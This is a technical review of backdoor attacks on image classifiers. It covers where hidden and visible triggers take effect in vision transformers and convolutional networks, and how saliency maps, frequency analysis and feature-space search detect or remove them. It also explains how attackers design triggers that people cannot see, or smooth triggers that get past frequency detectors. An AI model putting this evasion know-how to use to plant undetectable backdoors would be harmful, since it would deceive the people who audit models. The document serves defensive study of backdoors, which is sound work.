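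The appendix also reports a side effect that clean accuracy barely reflects, which is a drop in recall, apparently for the target class. Recall here is the share of images truly belonging to that class that the model recognises. For WaNet on CIFAR-100 at 5% poisoning, recall fell from 75% to 14%, and for TrojanNN it fell from 90% to zero. With 100 classes, losing one entirely lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. A model that never predicts the target class also has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate alone proves little for TrojanNN. The share of TrojanNN images that got their true label back is better evidence, and it rose from 0.3% to 55.7%.

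The damage to the target class makes sense because a working trigger has to raise that class's score, so the average shift can include ordinary evidence for the class as well as whatever is specific to the trigger. The test is good evidence that the backdoor depends on this direction, but not that the direction represents only the trigger. In some models, the trigger is easier to separate from the ordinary class evidence. Removing the direction of the BadNets patch on CIFAR-100 at 5% poisoning cut attack success from 78.7% to zero and still left the target class with 70% recall, down from 91%.

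Computing r_l requires the trigger, so this analysis is not a defence. Karayalçin and colleagues use the direction to study where each trigger takes effect.

### Hidden triggers reach the [CLS] token earlier

Adding the [CLS] direction to clean images has almost no effect in the first few layers. The share of images that flip to the target class then rises sharply over two or three layers. This rise comes earlier for WaNet, SSBA and BppAttack than for the static triggers, which put the same pattern in the same place in every image. For SSBA, it begins at layer 6 on CIFAR-10 and at layer 5 on the other two datasets. The curves for each attack look much alike across datasets and poison rates.

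For the static triggers, by contrast, adding the all-token direction works from the earliest layers, so the network represents a visible trigger early on. That information stays in the tiles where the trigger is until later layers move it to the [CLS] token. The all-token direction is less effective in the earliest layers for WaNet, BppAttack and Input-Aware, presumably because these attacks change each picture differently and a single average fits those changes poorly.

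Karayalçin and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a single token can detect. BppAttack reduces the colour depth everywhere, so every tile contains the same kind of evidence, which the network can easily pool. Blend also covers the whole picture, but if the second picture is a cartoon cat, one tile contains an ear and another a whisker, so the network needs a different detector for each position before it can combine the results. For a white square in one corner, the network has to find the one tile that contains the square.

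This interpretation is plausible, but the study has no separate experiment to test it. WaNet fits it less well than BppAttack, because the warp pulls different parts of the picture in different directions. The tokens would need to capture something the warped tiles have in common, perhaps the slight blur from resampling the pixels.

Differences in training are another possible explanation, but only for part of the pattern. WaNet and BppAttack add special training steps, whereas SSBA needs only poisoned data and still reaches the [CLS] token early.

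To check whether the result depends on ViT-B-16, Karayalçin and colleagues planted the BadNets patch and WaNet in two other transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, using Tiny-ImageNet. Swin-S has no [CLS] token, so they used the average over all tokens instead. Steering worked only in the last few layers for the patch, but started working around the middle for WaNet. This supports the ordering, although the test covered only one visible and one hidden trigger.

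### Attention heads and MLPs

The two kinds of trigger also seem to affect different components. *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits the final representation of an image into the contributions of individual components. An attention step consists of several heads, each of which draws information from its own selection of tiles. Local patch triggers mainly affected attention heads, mostly in the last layer, though some heads in that layer kept their original functions, such as representing colour or location. Triggers spread over the whole image mainly affected MLPs, across several late layers.

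This fits the explanation based on single tokens. An MLP processes one token at a time, so it can detect a change present in every tile, whereas a patch in one tile affects the [CLS] token only if attention carries the information there. The findings about layers fit less well, because He and colleagues place even the image-wide triggers in late layers, not the middle ones. However, they measured contributions to the final representation, and a component can contribute late to a backdoor that first became effective earlier.

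In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at which tiles each attention head draws on when it updates the [CLS] token. On a clean picture, different heads attend to different regions. A patch trigger makes nearly all of them attend to the same spot. With a faint overlay, some heads spread their attention over nearly every tile, while others concentrate on a few.

A measure of how much the attention heads overlap flagged between 90% and 100% of triggered images for three attacks with patch triggers, but none for BadVision, which uses a faint overlay. A measure of how unevenly the heads concentrate their attention flagged 96% of the BadVision images and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones.

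Both signals tended to peak in the deeper layers, even for the faint overlay. This only partly conflicts with the results on hidden triggers, because BadVision, like Blend, overlays a pattern on the whole image, and Blend reaches the [CLS] token relatively late. Huang and colleagues did not test WaNet, SSBA or BppAttack in their main comparison.

Unusual attention also does not prove that a network has learned a trigger feature. TrojViT, one of the three patch attacks, changes only the final classifier, yet its optimised trigger still makes the attention heads converge. An adversarial patch on a clean model might well have the same effect.

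### Adversarial perturbations can follow a hidden trigger's direction

If a network responds strongly to faint changes, an adversarial example might activate the backdoor by accident. Karayalçin and colleagues tested this with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes every pixel a little in the direction that most increases the model's error. They limited each pixel's total change to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 and did not target a particular class.

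They then compared the change in the [CLS] token with the backdoor direction, using cosine similarity. This is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. These are the averages for CIFAR-100 at a 5% poison rate:

| | Images that PGD moved to the target class, out of 3,200 | Similarity at layer 6, moved to target class | Similarity at layer 6, all others | Similarity at layer 11, moved to target class |
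|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 175 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| WaNet | 60 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.73 |
| BppAttack | 999 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.87 |

When PGD pushed an image into the target class of a WaNet or BppAttack model, it moved the image mostly along the backdoor direction, starting in the middle of the network. For the patch, this movement appeared only in the last layers, where some similarity is expected for any image that ends up in the target class. PGD could change each pixel value by at most 8. That is enough to reproduce BppAttack's rounding, which changes values by about 4, but not a white square.

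The result for WaNet is weaker than it looks in the table. Only 60 of 3,200 images, about 2%, went to the target class, so a defender who looked for the most common wrong label would not have identified that class. On CIFAR-10 at the same poison rate, about a third of the images went to WaNet's target class, but their average similarity at layer 8 was only 0.12. Results for SSBA were also inconsistent: on Tiny-ImageNet at 10% poisoning, PGD moved 2,224 images to SSBA's target class with a similarity of 0.81 at layer 6, while on CIFAR-100 it moved almost none.

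Karayalçin and colleagues also examined the layers in the reverse experiment, where they ran PGD on triggered images, which the models label as the target class. On CIFAR-100, PGD returned about a fifth to a third of the images to their original class for most attacks, far more than if it had picked one of the 99 other classes at random. The next table covers the CIFAR-10 images that returned to their original class, at a 10% poison rate. A value near −1 means that PGD moved the [CLS] token almost exactly opposite to the backdoor direction.

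| Layer | BadNets patch | TrojanNN | Blend | WaNet | SSBA | BppAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.13 | −0.27 | −0.21 | −0.73 | −0.64 | −0.56 |
| 7 | −0.19 | −0.44 | −0.47 | −0.81 | −0.85 | −0.75 |
| 8 | −0.16 | −0.54 | −0.64 | −0.83 | −0.88 | −0.87 |
| 9 | −0.40 | −0.77 | −0.94 | −0.82 | −0.91 | −0.90 |
| 10 | −0.85 | −0.81 | −0.96 | −0.78 | −0.95 | −0.90 |

The three hidden triggers reach a similarity of −0.56 or lower by layer 6, while the patch reaches that level only at layer 10. This agrees with the steering results. However, PGD on clean images also gives about −0.4 at layer 7, so part of SSBA's similarity is unrelated to removing the backdoor. Images that PGD moved to another wrong class had about the same values as those that returned to their original class, so undoing the trigger does not guarantee the right label.

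Input-Aware's trigger varies from picture to picture, as SSBA's does, but it is visible. On CIFAR-100 at 5% poisoning, its similarity was −0.08 at layer 10 and fell to −0.78 at layer 11. A trigger that changes with every picture therefore does not necessarily reach the [CLS] token early.

### A trace in the early weights

The residual stream suggests a way to look for early backdoors without any images. Suppose that an early layer adds W h to the [CLS] token, where h is a list of intermediate values, and that later layers leave this addition alone. If c is the list of weights that the final layer uses for some class (w_c in the earlier notation), the addition changes the score of that class by

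c · (W h) = (cᵀW) · h

Large entries in cᵀW therefore mean that an early layer can push the output directly towards that class. An honest network should have little use for such a shortcut, because its early layers have not yet worked out what is in the picture. (The formula leaves out the rescaling that transformers apply before the final layer.)

Karayalçin and colleagues compute cᵀW for every class over the first few layers, ignore signs, and build a score for the class from the entries above a threshold t. They then check whether the top class is an outlier:

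Z = (top score − second score) / (standard deviation of all scores except the top one)

If the standard deviation is smaller than t, they divide by t instead. They count a model as backdoored when Z is above 3. Suppose the top class scores 12, the runner-up scores 2, and the standard deviation is 1. Then Z is 10, and the top class is the suspected target.

This score finds triggers that people can hardly see more easily than visible ones. It finds WaNet and BppAttack easily for many combinations of threshold and number of layers, though SSBA is often borderline. It fails completely on patch triggers such as TrojanNN, which makes sense if the network moves information about them to the [CLS] token only in later layers.

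The special training steps of WaNet and BppAttack might also contribute to their high scores, since SSBA, which needs only poisoned data, scores lower. The method takes about a minute per model and needs no data, but a defender has to choose the threshold and the number of layers. The published results are for backdoored models, so they don't show how often a clean model would exceed the threshold. Karayalçin and colleagues expect that an attacker who controls training could get around the method fairly easily.

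A score of this kind is useful for vision transformers because the Lipschitz bound used for convolutional networks does not apply to them. Tajalli and colleagues left their vision transformer out of the channel and weight measurements for that reason.

### Convolutional networks

The backdoor direction appears in convolutional networks as well as transformers. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) computed the same kind of average difference in ResNet-18 and VGG-19. For a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, they took ResNet-18's features for 100 clean images and moved them gradually along the direction. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to 90% after 60% of the full trigger shift, and to nearly 100% after all of it. In the last layer, the direction strongly raised the target class's score and barely changed the others.

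It is much less clear whether hidden triggers also take effect earlier in convolutional networks. These networks have no [CLS] token, so the main test has no direct equivalent. Gu and colleagues found dedicated first-layer filters in their digit classifier, which matches one part of the transformer results, that early layers can detect a visible trigger at its location.

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, compared triggered images with honest images of the target class at every layer of ResNet18 and MobileNetV2. They tested six attacks, including the patch, Blend, WaNet and SSBA. They averaged the honest images' features at each layer and measured how closely each image's features pointed in the same direction as that average. For every attack, visible or hidden, the honest images began to line up with the average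 in the second half of the network, and the triggered images followed a few layers later, once the backdoor took effect. The gap between the two groups was therefore widest at one of the later layers.

These results measure separation, not the trigger shift, so they do not directly contradict the transformer results. But they give no sign that SSBA takes effect in much earlier layers than a patch does in a convolutional network. They also show that images with the trigger can be poorly separated from clean ones in the layer before the final classification. In MobileNetV2 trained on traffic signs, the features of images with the patch were similar to those of clean target-class images by the end of the feature extractor. Activation clustering, which uses that layer, detected 0.3% of the images with the patch. A detector built on the layers with the widest gap detected 99.99%, with false alarms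 on about 6% of clean images.

Other studies of convolutional networks also point to later layers, but they don't find an order among the triggers. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) describes a method that splits a network at a chosen layer and searches for a backdoor in the features there. The method judged 86.5% of models correctly when it split them at the ninth convolutional layer and 94.75% at the last. The paper argues that benign and backdoor features are less mixed in deeper layers. *BAN* (2024) found that the backdoors of WaNet, BppAttack and Input-Aware were more prominent in the final features than those of the patch and Blend. Hidden triggers therefore stand out at the end of a convolutional network too, wherever they first take effect.

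Abbasi and colleagues say that WaNet alters mid-level features across many layers, and that this lets it get past simple checks of single layers. The claim about mid-level features agrees with WaNet's appearance in the middle of a transformer. The claim about single-layer checks applies less to someone who already knows the trigger, since Karayalçin and colleagues removed WaNet using a single direction taken from one layer.

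The adversarial results do not fully carry over either. When Abad and colleagues ran untargeted PGD on backdoored ResNet-18 models, the target class was among the least common wrong labels. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, it appeared only 1.03% of the time, although the backdoor in that model was weak, with a success rate of about 60%. By contrast, earlier work that Karayalçin and colleagues cite found that a disproportionate share of errors in convolutional networks went to the target class.

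All of these layer-by-layer comparisons, except the work on CLIP and the attention heads, used image classifiers trained on fairly small images or few classes. The exact layer where a trigger appears is unlikely to be the same in other networks. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023) found that, in several convolutional networks, the layers that matter most to a backdoor varied with the architecture, its depth, the training data, the shape of the trigger and the type of attack.

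## Can saliency maps show a trigger that people cannot see?

Saliency maps can often locate a trigger that is a compact patch, though not reliably, and there is little evidence that they can reveal one spread over the whole picture. A map shows which parts of the picture contributed to the label, which helps little when the trigger is everywhere. Methods that measure a property of the whole input have a better chance of detecting such a trigger, and they can flag a picture as suspicious without showing what the trigger looks like.

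### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, usually works on the last convolutional layer of a network. The output of that layer is a stack of small grids, one per channel. A_k(i, j) is the response of channel k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. To explain the score of a class c, Grad-CAM first gives each channel a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score over the grid:

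α_k = (1/Z) × sum over all cells of ∂(score of c) / ∂A_k(i, j)

A positive weight means that stronger responses in this channel would raise the score. The map adds up the weighted channels in each cell and replaces negative totals with zero:

map(i, j) = max(0, sum over k of α_k · A_k(i, j))

Software then stretches the grid to the size of the picture and colours it.

Suppose a network with two channels on a 2×2 grid labels a triggered image of a car "cat". The first channel responds to the trigger and has a weight of 0.5. The second responds to car features, which count against "cat", and has a weight of −0.25.

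| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car channel | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Trigger channel, white square in the corner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Resulting map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Trigger channel, trigger spread over the picture | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resulting map | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The trigger channel adds up to 4 in both cases, so a network that averages each channel before its final layer would give "cat" the same score. The map for the white square is correctly hottest at the bottom right. The map for the spread trigger is also hottest there, but only because that area contains no part of the car to lower the "cat" score. Since software usually rescales a map so that its highest value gets the hottest colour, a viewer would see a strong hot spot over empty road.

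The grid is also coarse. In a standard ResNet-50 with pictures 224 pixels wide, it has 7×7 cells, each covering 32×32 pixels. It can show which corner a sticker is in, but not the shape of a slight warp or a change in colour depth. A finer grid would not solve the problem, because BppAttack alters the whole picture. An accurate map could therefore highlight all of it, much like the map of a network without a backdoor that relies on the whole scene.

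### Find the hot region, then transplant it or paint over it

Two early defences used Grad-CAM to deal with triggers when a suspicious picture arrived at run time. Neither required prior knowledge of the trigger.

SentiNet, from Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), transplants the hot region:

1. Compute the heatmap for the predicted label and for other likely labels, and keep the region that matters only for the predicted one.
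2. Cut out this region and paste it onto a set of clean pictures.
3. Count how many of them change to the suspicious label.
4. Paste harmless noise of the same shape in the same place, and record how confident the network remains.
5. Flag the input if the two results together are unlike those of clean inputs.

The noise matters because a large ordinary object can change a label just by covering what was underneath. If the network stays confident with the noise but labels dogs and ships as cats with the cut-out region, covering cannot be the reason the labels changed.

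Februus, from Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), instead repairs the picture by deleting the pixels where the heatmap exceeds a threshold and filling the hole with a generative network trained to complete pictures. It then classifies the repaired picture. Doan and colleagues reported that the attack's success rate fell from 100% to near zero.

These methods suit a trigger that fits inside the hot region. If the trigger warps the whole image, SentiNet would transplant a slightly bent piece of the car, which may not carry enough of the warp to change another image's label. Februus would repair one piece and leave the rest of the image warped. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) says that a defence is built against one kind of attack and tends to work well only when its assumptions about the attacker and the defender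 hold.

### Do heatmaps find a patch that is there?

Even when the trigger is a visible patch, the region a saliency map highlights often misses part of it. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested seven saliency methods on 36 backdoored ImageNet classifiers, using pictures that carried a visible trigger and had fooled the model. They used the trigger's known location only to score the maps. The test therefore resembles the situation of a run-time defence that has received a triggered picture, not that of an auditor who has only clean ones.

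One of their measures, the recovery rate, is how often the model returned to the true label after they drew a box around the hot region and restored the original pixels inside it. This test is easier than a real defense, because a defender does not have the original pixels and must generate replacements, as Februus does.

The table gives recovery rates for a grey square in the bottom right corner. LIME, the other method shown, hides different parts of the picture and fits a linear model to the changes in the output.

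| Network | Width of square in pixels | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 20 | 63% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 40 | 13% | 75% |
| VGG-16 | 60 | 24% | 60% |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 100% | 97% |
| ResNet-50 | 40 | 100% | 68% |
| ResNet-50 | 60 | 92% | 81% |
| AlexNet | 20 | 49% | 86% |
| AlexNet | 40 | 63% | 86% |
| AlexNet | 60 | 57% | 60% |

Grad-CAM did well on ResNet-50 because its box covered the whole square, often along with a large area around it. For the smallest square, the box and the trigger shared only 16% of their combined area, yet every picture recovered. On VGG-16 and AlexNet, Grad-CAM marked a small area inside the square, and the trigger pixels outside that area could still set off the backdoor. Even on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's recovery rate was 47% when the largest square appeared at random positions.

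Lin and colleagues conclude that leftover trigger pixels make it hard to clean inputs with saliency-map methods such as SentiNet and Februus. They also found that more of the trigger survived cleaning as its size increased. This is discouraging for hidden triggers, because a change to the whole picture is the extreme case of a large trigger.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, compared 16 saliency methods with a simple edge detector, which marks outlines in the picture without using the network. They too supplied triggered pictures and knew where the patch was. Each patch was 64 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide, and they blurred its edges so that the network could not simply learn to recognise a sharp border.

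For a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, each map was scored on how closely it matched the patch's true position. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods were modestly better than the edge detector on average. The remaining ten were not, even though the trigger was large, visible and present in every picture.

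### Testing regions without a heatmap

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) introduces TRIM, a defence that follows the same plan as Februus but tests regions of the picture directly instead of using a heatmap. It is designed for a defender who can see only the model's predictions. A separate segmentation model divides the picture into regions, and TRIM ignores any larger than a quarter of the picture, since these are likely to be the main object or the background. It paints over each remaining region in turn and queries the classifier again. If the label changes, TRIM treats the region as suspicious. Finally, it paints over all the suspicious regions together.

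On CIFAR-10, the average success rate of five attacks fell from 97.94% to 3.77%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.89% to 85.83%. On ten ImageNet classes, the average attack success rate fell from 78.45% to 5.06%, though one of the five attacks had worked only about 10% of the time to begin with. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for triggers that are harder to isolate than a single patch.

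| Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Blend | 100% | 6.13% |
| Two separate triggers | 91.56% | 3.45% |
| One trigger split into several pieces | 88.21% | 2.03% |
| Input-Aware (a different pattern for each picture) | 98.12% | 16.34% |

The Blend result is the most relevant here. It is surprising because the overlay covers the regions TRIM leaves unchanged as well as those it paints over. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy argue that removing some pieces of a split trigger can weaken the rest enough to change the label, and the same may be true of an overlay. The weaker result for Input-Aware agrees with the survey by Abbasi and colleagues, who say that many classical defences handle reusable patches but struggle when the trigger depends on the image.

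The tests did not include WaNet, BppAttack or SSBA, so they do not show whether TRIM can remove a trigger that people do not notice. Painting over more of the picture is not an easy remedy. In a test with a patch on the ImageNet classes, raising the setting that controls how much TRIM may repaint from 0.15 to 0.50 cut clean accuracy from 78.5% to 38.2% and raised the remaining attack success from 3.6% to 12.1%.

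### When nobody knows what to look for

An auditor who checks a model before deployment usually has clean pictures but doesn't know what the trigger is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, distinguished this case from the easier one where the tester knows what to look for. They planted artificial signals in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs so that each signal predicted one class. They treated two of the signals, a small text tag and a pattern of stripes, as visible and the third, a blurred background, as non-visible.

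These signals work much like triggers. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as reliant on a signal if adding it made the model assign more than 85% of pictures from other classes to the chosen class. This share is essentially an attack success rate. In a normal model, it was below 10%.

They compared saliency maps with a measure of visual similarity. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. These are the results for the tag in hand X-rays, using four gradient-based methods:

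| Maps compared | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant model on tagged pictures, and an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged pictures, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant and normal models, both on untagged pictures | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

In the first row, the tester already suspects the tag and has pictures that contain it, and all four methods highlight it fairly well. In the second row, the maps highlight the tag almost as much even though the model does not use it, so a tester who sees a hot spot over a strange mark cannot conclude that the model depends on that mark. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the tester knew about the signal.

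The third row covers an auditor who has only untagged pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the problem in this case. For three of the four methods, though, the similarity is weak, so the reliant model's maps did differ from the normal model's. But an auditor with only one model has no normal map for comparison, and the maps of two normal models might also differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, suggests that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown signals, and proposes a way to compare this ability across types of explanation.

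A user study is better evidence of what people can do with these maps. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Half the study's conditions warned them about possible false signals. The table gives median answers for models that relied on such a signal.

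| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The heatmaps made people a little more cautious, but the median participant who saw them did not reject the model. The median participant rejected it only in the group that was warned and saw TCAV. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names and illustrates with examples, so it works only when somebody has thought of the right concept. A defender can test for "hospital tag" but is unlikely to think of testing for one particular warp.

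### Generating pictures of the trigger

Feature-synthesis tools need no triggered pictures. They search for new images that strongly activate a chosen output, in the hope that the result will resemble the trigger. Casper and colleagues planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 and tried nine such tools. Four triggers were patches, such as a smiley or a strawberry. Four were styles that changed the look of the whole picture, such as wood grain or jaguar fur. The other four were ordinary objects already in some photographs, such as forks.

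They then showed the generated images to 1,000 people, who had to pick the true trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool led people to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none worked for the style triggers.

The participants were in a much better position than a real defender, because the tools were aimed at the correct target class and the true trigger was always one of the options. Weak backdoors do not explain the failure on styles, since the four style triggers worked between 82% and 100% of the time. Style triggers are easy to see, but like a hidden trigger they are spread over the picture. Tools that could not produce a recognisable image of wood grain seem unlikely to produce one for a loss of colour depth.

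*Rethinking interpretation* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023) had more success with an "input-agnostic" saliency map, which is made for a class rather than for a single picture. The method starts with a black image and repeatedly changes it so that subtracting it from many different pictures pushes them all towards the chosen class. A limit on the total size of the image stops a few extreme pixels from producing the whole effect, and a clean-up step removes parts that the network does not respond to.

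Akhtar and Jalwana applied the method to three VGG-16 networks with visible triggers. In one, a Nike sign made the network label any picture "castle", and the maps for "castle" contained recognisable traces of the sign. The maps can be made without triggered pictures, which is an advantage over Grad-CAM. But Akhtar and Jalwana knew the target class and the trigger, and they did not test whether someone without that knowledge would notice the sign. One map took about 19 minutes for VGG-16, so checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about 13 days on the same hardware. They also say that the study did not cover non-visible triggers.

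### Looking for the smallest part that keeps the output

Cognitive Distillation turns the size of the evidence into a measurement. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*. For each picture x, the method learns a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. A value of 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with random colour δ:

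masked picture = m · x + (1 − m) · δ

The mask must keep the network's output close to the original while preserving as little of the picture as possible. The method therefore minimises

change in the output + a × (sum of the mask) + b × (roughness of the mask)

where a and b set the balance. The last term discourages scattered single pixels. The sum of the finished mask serves as the score, and an unusually small sum marks a suspicious picture.

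A small mask is easy to understand when the trigger is a white square, but Huang, Ma and colleagues also found small masks for triggers of many other forms and sizes, including ones that cover the whole picture. This is probably because the signs of the trigger are redundant. If a picture has 64 tiles, each with the same faint sign of the trigger, and any eight are enough to produce nearly the full response, the mask can discard the other 56. Recognising a real cat may require its ears, eyes and outline together, so the mask has to keep more. This explanation agrees with Karayalçin and colleagues' finding that hidden triggers reach a vision transformer's classification token early, perhaps because every tile contains similar evidence.

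Of the methods based on position in the image, this one provides the best evidence that hidden triggers can be detected. It works without prior knowledge of the trigger, but the pictures it examines must include triggered ones, as a poisoned training set does. It identifies suspicious pictures but doesn't reveal the trigger, because a few tiles from a warped picture of a car look like tiles from an unwarped one.

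A small mask does not prove that a network has a backdoor. A clean network might recognise a tennis ball from a small yellow patch, and Huang, Ma and colleagues suggest using the same masks to find biases in face datasets. An attacker who controls training could also try to remove the redundancy by training the network to ignore partial triggers.

### Looking at frequencies instead of places

Frequency analysis uses neither the network nor the position of the trigger. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, used the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of waves. Slow waves describe gradual changes in brightness and fast waves describe fine detail. With only two neighbouring pixels, the slow part is proportional to their sum and the fast part to their difference. Pixels with values 100 and 102 differ by 2. If a white patch begins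 at the second pixel and raises it to 255, the difference becomes 155.

Neighbouring pixels in natural photographs tend to be similar, so most of the image's energy is in low spatial frequencies. Many triggers disturb this pattern. A patch has edges, an overlay combines two unrelated pictures, and some faint triggers are fine noise.

Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the frequency patterns of clean and altered pictures. For training, they altered clean pictures with random blocks, noise, shadows and faint overlays instead of real triggers. They then tested the classifier on real triggers, and the average detection rate was 98.5%. The table compares some of the CIFAR-10 results with those of a similar detector that used ordinary pixels.

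| Trigger | Detected from frequencies | Detected from pixels |
|---|---|---|
| White square | 90.5% | 1.4% |
| Blend | 96.3% | 30.9% |
| Faint noise over the picture | 99.99% | 56.5% |
| Small change to a few pixels | 100% | 0% |

The attackers designed the last two triggers to escape human attention, so detecting them is direct evidence that a method with no prior knowledge of a trigger can find one that people miss. Both were easier for the method to detect than the white square, which anyone can see. As with the internal traces, a trigger's visibility to people was a poor guide to how easily the method found it.

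The detector wrongly flagged about 2% of clean pictures in CIFAR-10, 1% in a set of celebrity faces and 12% in a set of traffic signs. We can calculate these rates from the published accuracy and detection rates because half of each test set was clean. If 1 in 100 traffic-sign pictures had a trigger, a 12% false-alarm rate would mean that only about 1 in 13 flagged pictures had one, even if the detector caught every trigger.

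The detector also transferred poorly at first. After training on CIFAR-10, it flagged about 63% of clean traffic signs. Further training on 100 clean traffic signs and 100 altered copies cut this to about 17%, but the detection rate for Blend fell from 96.2% to 45.7%.

The 98.5% figure covers the triggers of 2021 but not WaNet, BppAttack or SSBA. SSBA adds faint noise, so it might leave a similar mark. BppAttack's dithering should also add some fine detail. WaNet is probably the hardest of the three to detect, because its smooth warp mostly moves existing content and may blur it slightly.

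Zeng and colleagues also showed that an attacker can avoid the fast waves. When they blurred existing triggers, the attacks succeeded only about 76% of the time on average, so they built a smooth trigger step by step. At each step, they found the change that pushed pictures towards the target class, filtered out its fast waves and added the rest to the trigger. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded 97.25% of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures was 84.5%, compared with 85.5% for a clean network.

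The defender can respond by training the detector on smooth triggers. When Zeng and colleagues trained it further on a blurred pattern, it learned to recognise that pattern but not other smooth triggers. Training it on their strongest smooth trigger worked better. It then detected 89.4% of blurred triggers it had not seen and reduced the strongest trigger's success rate to 19.7%. The defender still has to anticipate what sort of smooth trigger an attacker would build.

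## Can internal features expose a trigger nobody knows about?

Most of the clear evidence about backdoor features comes from researchers who already had the trigger. They used triggered images to compute the backdoor direction and trigger-activated change, but a defender may have no such images. Several methods can still detect a backdoor from internal features without knowing the trigger, and some also identify the target class. These methods do not necessarily recover the attacker's own trigger, and they cannot show that somebody planted the feature on purpose.

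What a defender can try depends on what they have:

- With the poisoned training set, they have triggered pictures but do not know which ones they are. Spectral signatures and similar tests look for these pictures as a group.
- With a trained network and a few clean pictures, they have no triggered examples at all and must search for a change that acts like a trigger.
- With the weights alone, they can only look for something odd in how the network computes its scores, as the early-layer score for vision transformers does.

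### Reconstructing a trigger in feature space

Early search methods such as Neural Cleanse look for a small patch that makes the model give every clean picture the same label. If such a patch exists for some class, that class is probably the target of a backdoor. The search assumes that one fixed pattern of pixels works on every picture. This is true when the trigger is a white square but not when it is a warp, because a warp moves each picture's own content.

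*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* moves the search for triggers to the network's internal features. Its method, FeatureRE, relies on the fact that the same trigger works on pictures of cars, ships and dogs. Some group of internal features should therefore take nearly the same values on every triggered picture.

FeatureRE splits the network at its last convolutional layer. For a clean picture, a is the list of features at that layer, and B is the rest of the network, which turns features into a label. A mask m marks the features that belong to the suspected trigger, and t holds the values they take when the trigger is present. The method minimises

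loss of B((1 − m) · a + m · t) for the suspected target class

where the dots mean multiplying entry by entry. Suppose the layer has four features, and the network answers "cat" whenever the fourth is near 9. A clean car gives (3, 1, 0, 0) and a clean ship (0, 2, 5, 0). If the mask selects only the fourth feature and t sets it to 9, these become (3, 1, 0, 9) and (0, 2, 5, 9), and the network labels both "cat".

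Without further limits, the search would succeed for every class, because it could overwrite all the features with those of a real cat. FeatureRE therefore limits the mask to about 5% of the features. It also trains a second network, F, to alter clean pictures, and takes t from the average features of the altered pictures. F may change each picture only slightly, and the masked features must be nearly the same across the altered pictures. The defender repeats the search for each possible target class and flags the model if the reconstructed features change the label more than 80% of the time.

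The method needs ten clean pictures per class, and its accuracy drops sharply with fewer. The table shows how many of 20 CIFAR-10 networks it flagged for each attack, next to the results of K-Arm, which searches among pixel patterns.

| Networks | Flagged by FeatureRE | Flagged by K-Arm |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Image filter | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| WaNet | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
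| Input-Aware | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Clean | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Searching in feature space detects warp triggers almost as well as patch triggers, while searching in pixel space misses most warp triggers. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, FeatureRE, which searches in feature space, flagged four of five networks with an SSBA backdoor and none of the five clean networks.

One false alarm in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. In the paper's comparisons on other datasets and networks, the method wrongly flagged one of 65 clean models. The rate also depends on the settings. When the search could change the pictures more, it detected all 20 Input-Aware networks, but false alarms rose from one to three.

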